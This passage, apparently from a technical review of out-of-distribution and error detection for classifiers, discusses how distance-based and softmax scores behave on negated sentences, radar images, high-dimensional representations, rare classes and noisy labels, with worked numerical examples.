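With two classes, a model that gets exactly one version right must have given both the same label. For BERT this is (92.2 − 82.4) + (89.8 − 82.4) = 17.2 per cent of the pairs, and for RoBERTa it is 12.4 per cent. So the fine-tuned models tell most of these pairs apart but miss the reversal in about one in seven. Tasks that require comparing two sentences are harder. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), BERT was trained on a small set of original pairs to judge whether one sentence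 follows from another. Its accuracy fell from 72.2 per cent on original pairs to 39.7 per cent on edited ones.

These are predictions. Two reviews can get different labels while lying close together on either side of the boundary. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT (2021)* found that fine-tuning widens the gaps between classes in word-labelling tasks, which suggests that correctly labelled pairs do move apart. However, the paper didn't measure pairs of this kind.

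In general-purpose text representations, a sentence can be closer to its negation than to a light rewording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) measures this for a long sentence about research grants that "may be available". The sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version that says "may very well be available" and 0.98 with its negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the general problem to the way such models learn from the words that surround each word. For example, "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" appear in much the same contexts.

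The representation may still contain the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a text moved its vector in an image-text model by 31 per cent of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction. For two vectors of length 1 that are 0.31 apart, the cosine distance is 0.31² / 2 ≈ 0.05, so their similarity is 0.95. A classifier can learn to use that direction, even though a distance that weighs all directions equally barely changes.

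### Radar images that were far but right

The clearest evidence of the opposite failure comes from images. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish ten kinds of target on simulated radar images with heavy random noise added. They then applied Sun and colleagues' k-th neighbour rule with k = 1 and a threshold meant to flag about 1 per cent of images like the training ones.

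Without the added noise, the rule rated the simulated images as very unfamiliar. For one network, it flagged 92.0 per cent of them, yet the network classified 91.0 per cent of the whole set correctly. The network was right on 91.7 per cent of the 1,238 flagged images, compared with 83.2 per cent of the 107 that passed. Rejecting the flagged images would have discarded 1,135 correct predictions to avoid 103 wrong ones, and the remaining predictions would have been less accurate than the full set.

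Distance did give some warning of errors on real radar images taken from similar angles. For the least accurate of the four networks that Rainey and colleagues examined closely, predictions were correct for 52 per cent of the flagged images and 76 per cent of the others. The rule flagged 47 per cent of this network's errors and 23 per cent of its correct predictions.

However, the share of images flagged was a poor guide to accuracy on a new source. On real images taken from a steeper angle, the rule flagged 88 per cent for a network that got 26 per cent of the images right, and 96 per cent for another that got 81 per cent right. Across 50 trained networks, the share of images the rule did not flag had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy on only one of four datasets, where the correlation was weak (0.36).

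These are small radar images, so a text classifier may behave differently. The closest text result is Schmaltz's, where the SDM rule rejected nearly all the social media posts, although the adaptor labelled most of them correctly. That rule also uses labels and logits, so the result doesn't test distance alone.

### The argument that detection methods answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that these failures come from the basic approach, so a better formula will not remove them. An engineer wants to know whether an input comes from a different source. A distance score measures whether the input's representation is unusual, and a softmax score measures whether the model is uncertain between the labels it knows. Either score can be low for an input that does come from a different source.

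In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then received pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to represent the differences between dogs and cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7 per cent.

Another experiment looked for the limit of what any score could achieve. The researchers trained a linear classifier on representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups. With representations from the largest model tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, its error was still over 5 per cent on the hardest set. The researchers call this error irreducible for any method that uses the representations. That is a little too strong, because a distance score can separate the images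 with a curved boundary, which a linear classifier can't do.

Even a perfect model of the familiar data wouldn't be enough to identify unfamiliar inputs reliably. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A distance score treats −2 and 2 alike because they are equally far from the familiar centre. But if both sources are equally common, an input at 2 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while an input at −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar. Telling these cases apart requires knowing something about the unfamiliar source.

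Softmax confidence failed to detect a new source when a language model trained on MultiNLI was given sentence pairs from SNLI. At the threshold that passes 95 per cent of familiar pairs, more than 95 per cent of the SNLI pairs also passed. But SNLI is the same task, so the model may be confident because it can do the task, and flagging those pairs would be a mistake if the aim is to find errors. The paper also notes that people often want a model to cope with a new hospital's scans, and that merely recognising them as new is of little help.

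The best reply is that distance can be one of several inputs to a confidence score fitted on right and wrong predictions, with the fitting setting its weight. In the example with 100 reviews, where both sources have the same error rate, a fit on labelled reviews from both would give distance a weight of about zero, so including it would do no harm. ProCal takes a similar approach. SNGP's results are also encouraging, although its constrained training may account for part of them.

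The paper did test adding Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence, and found that it helped with some models and datasets but not consistently. This doesn't refute the reply, because a plain sum includes the distance even when it is useless, and the test was about detecting new sources rather than errors. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, fitted a small network to three inputs: Mahalanobis distance, similarity to the class centres and the spread of the softmax probabilities. Its average AUROC on unfamiliar images was 94.8 per cent, compared with 89.7 for nearest neighbours and 88.3 for an ensemble. The comparison was uneven, because the network was fitted using 5,000 house-number images and house numbers were also one of the three test sources, and it didn't test error detection either.

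The reply, like DAC and kNN-UE, has a serious limitation because a confidence fitted on familiar data has to extrapolate to distant inputs. Showing that the radar networks were mostly right required labelled data from the new source.

### Distances in hundreds of dimensions

Distances also become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. The squared distance between two random points is a sum with one term per dimension. With m independent dimensions, the sum grows in proportion to m, but its random variation grows only in proportion to √m. For points drawn from a bell curve, the distance typically varies by a fraction 1/√(2m) of its average, so random points in 768 dimensions are all about equally far apart, an effect called *distance concentration*.

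Distance concentration can hide a useful signal. Suppose restaurant reviews differ from film reviews by 3 standard deviations in one direction and not at all in 767 others. Distance from the film reviews' centre along that one direction separates the two kinds with an AUROC of about 97 per cent. With all 768 directions included, the AUROC falls to about 56 per cent, because a film review's squared distance averages 768, with a standard deviation of 39, and a restaurant review's averages 777.

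*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* provides evidence that irrelevant directions in a trained network's representations make distance worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The researchers compressed the representations with PCA and used the unfamiliar images to choose how many directions to keep. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. However, the best number of directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose it in advance without knowing what kind of unfamiliar images the network will receive.

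Compressing without that knowledge made little difference to the trust score or kNN-UE. Trained representations vary mostly in a limited number of directions, so the formula for random points overstates the problem. The problem seems to depend on how many of those directions are irrelevant to the question.

### Rare classes and wrong labels in the reference set

Very unequal class sizes in the reference set distort both signals. Suppose one class has 1% as many examples as another, and the two classes are spread over equally large 10-dimensional regions. The k-th nearest neighbours in the rare class are then 100^(1/10) ≈ 1.6 times as far away as those in the common class. A single distance threshold is therefore more likely to flag correct predictions for the rare class than for the common one.

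Label agreement has the opposite bias. If a reference set has nine positive reviews for every negative one, a new review that is equally typical of both classes will have about 90 per cent positive neighbours. That proportion is correct if new reviews have the same mix, but misleading if half of them are negative. Rare labels caused similar trouble for kNN-UE in entity recognition. Class centres can also be unreliable when examples are few. DUQ, a method that updates its centres during training, failed to train on CIFAR-100, which Postels and colleagues attribute to noisy centres because each class has only 600 images.

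Random labelling errors affect some scores much more than others. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, the agreement among 32 neighbours that should all match falls to 0.95 on average, which hardly matters. But the SDM rule for film reviews required at least 53 matching neighbours in a row. With 1 per cent of labels wrong, a run of 53 stays unbroken 0.99⁵³ = 59 per cent of the time, and with 5 per cent wrong, only 7 per cent of the time. Random errors would therefore make SDM abstain far more often.

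Fitted centres can hide labelling errors. Mukhoti and colleagues made a synthetic dataset with three classes and 4 per cent wrong labels, then fitted one bell curve to each class. The fitted curves showed no uncertainty about the label of a point that the wrong labels had made ambiguous. This is a toy example, and measurements on real text would be more convincing.

Consistent labelling errors are worse than random ones. If annotators misread the same kind of irony every time, the model learns their mistake, and a new ironic review has close neighbours that all have the same wrong label. If the same people labelled the held-out reviews, the wrong prediction is scored as right there too, so neither calibration nor a fitted confidence can correct the error. Finding such errors requires new labels from someone who reads the reviews differently.
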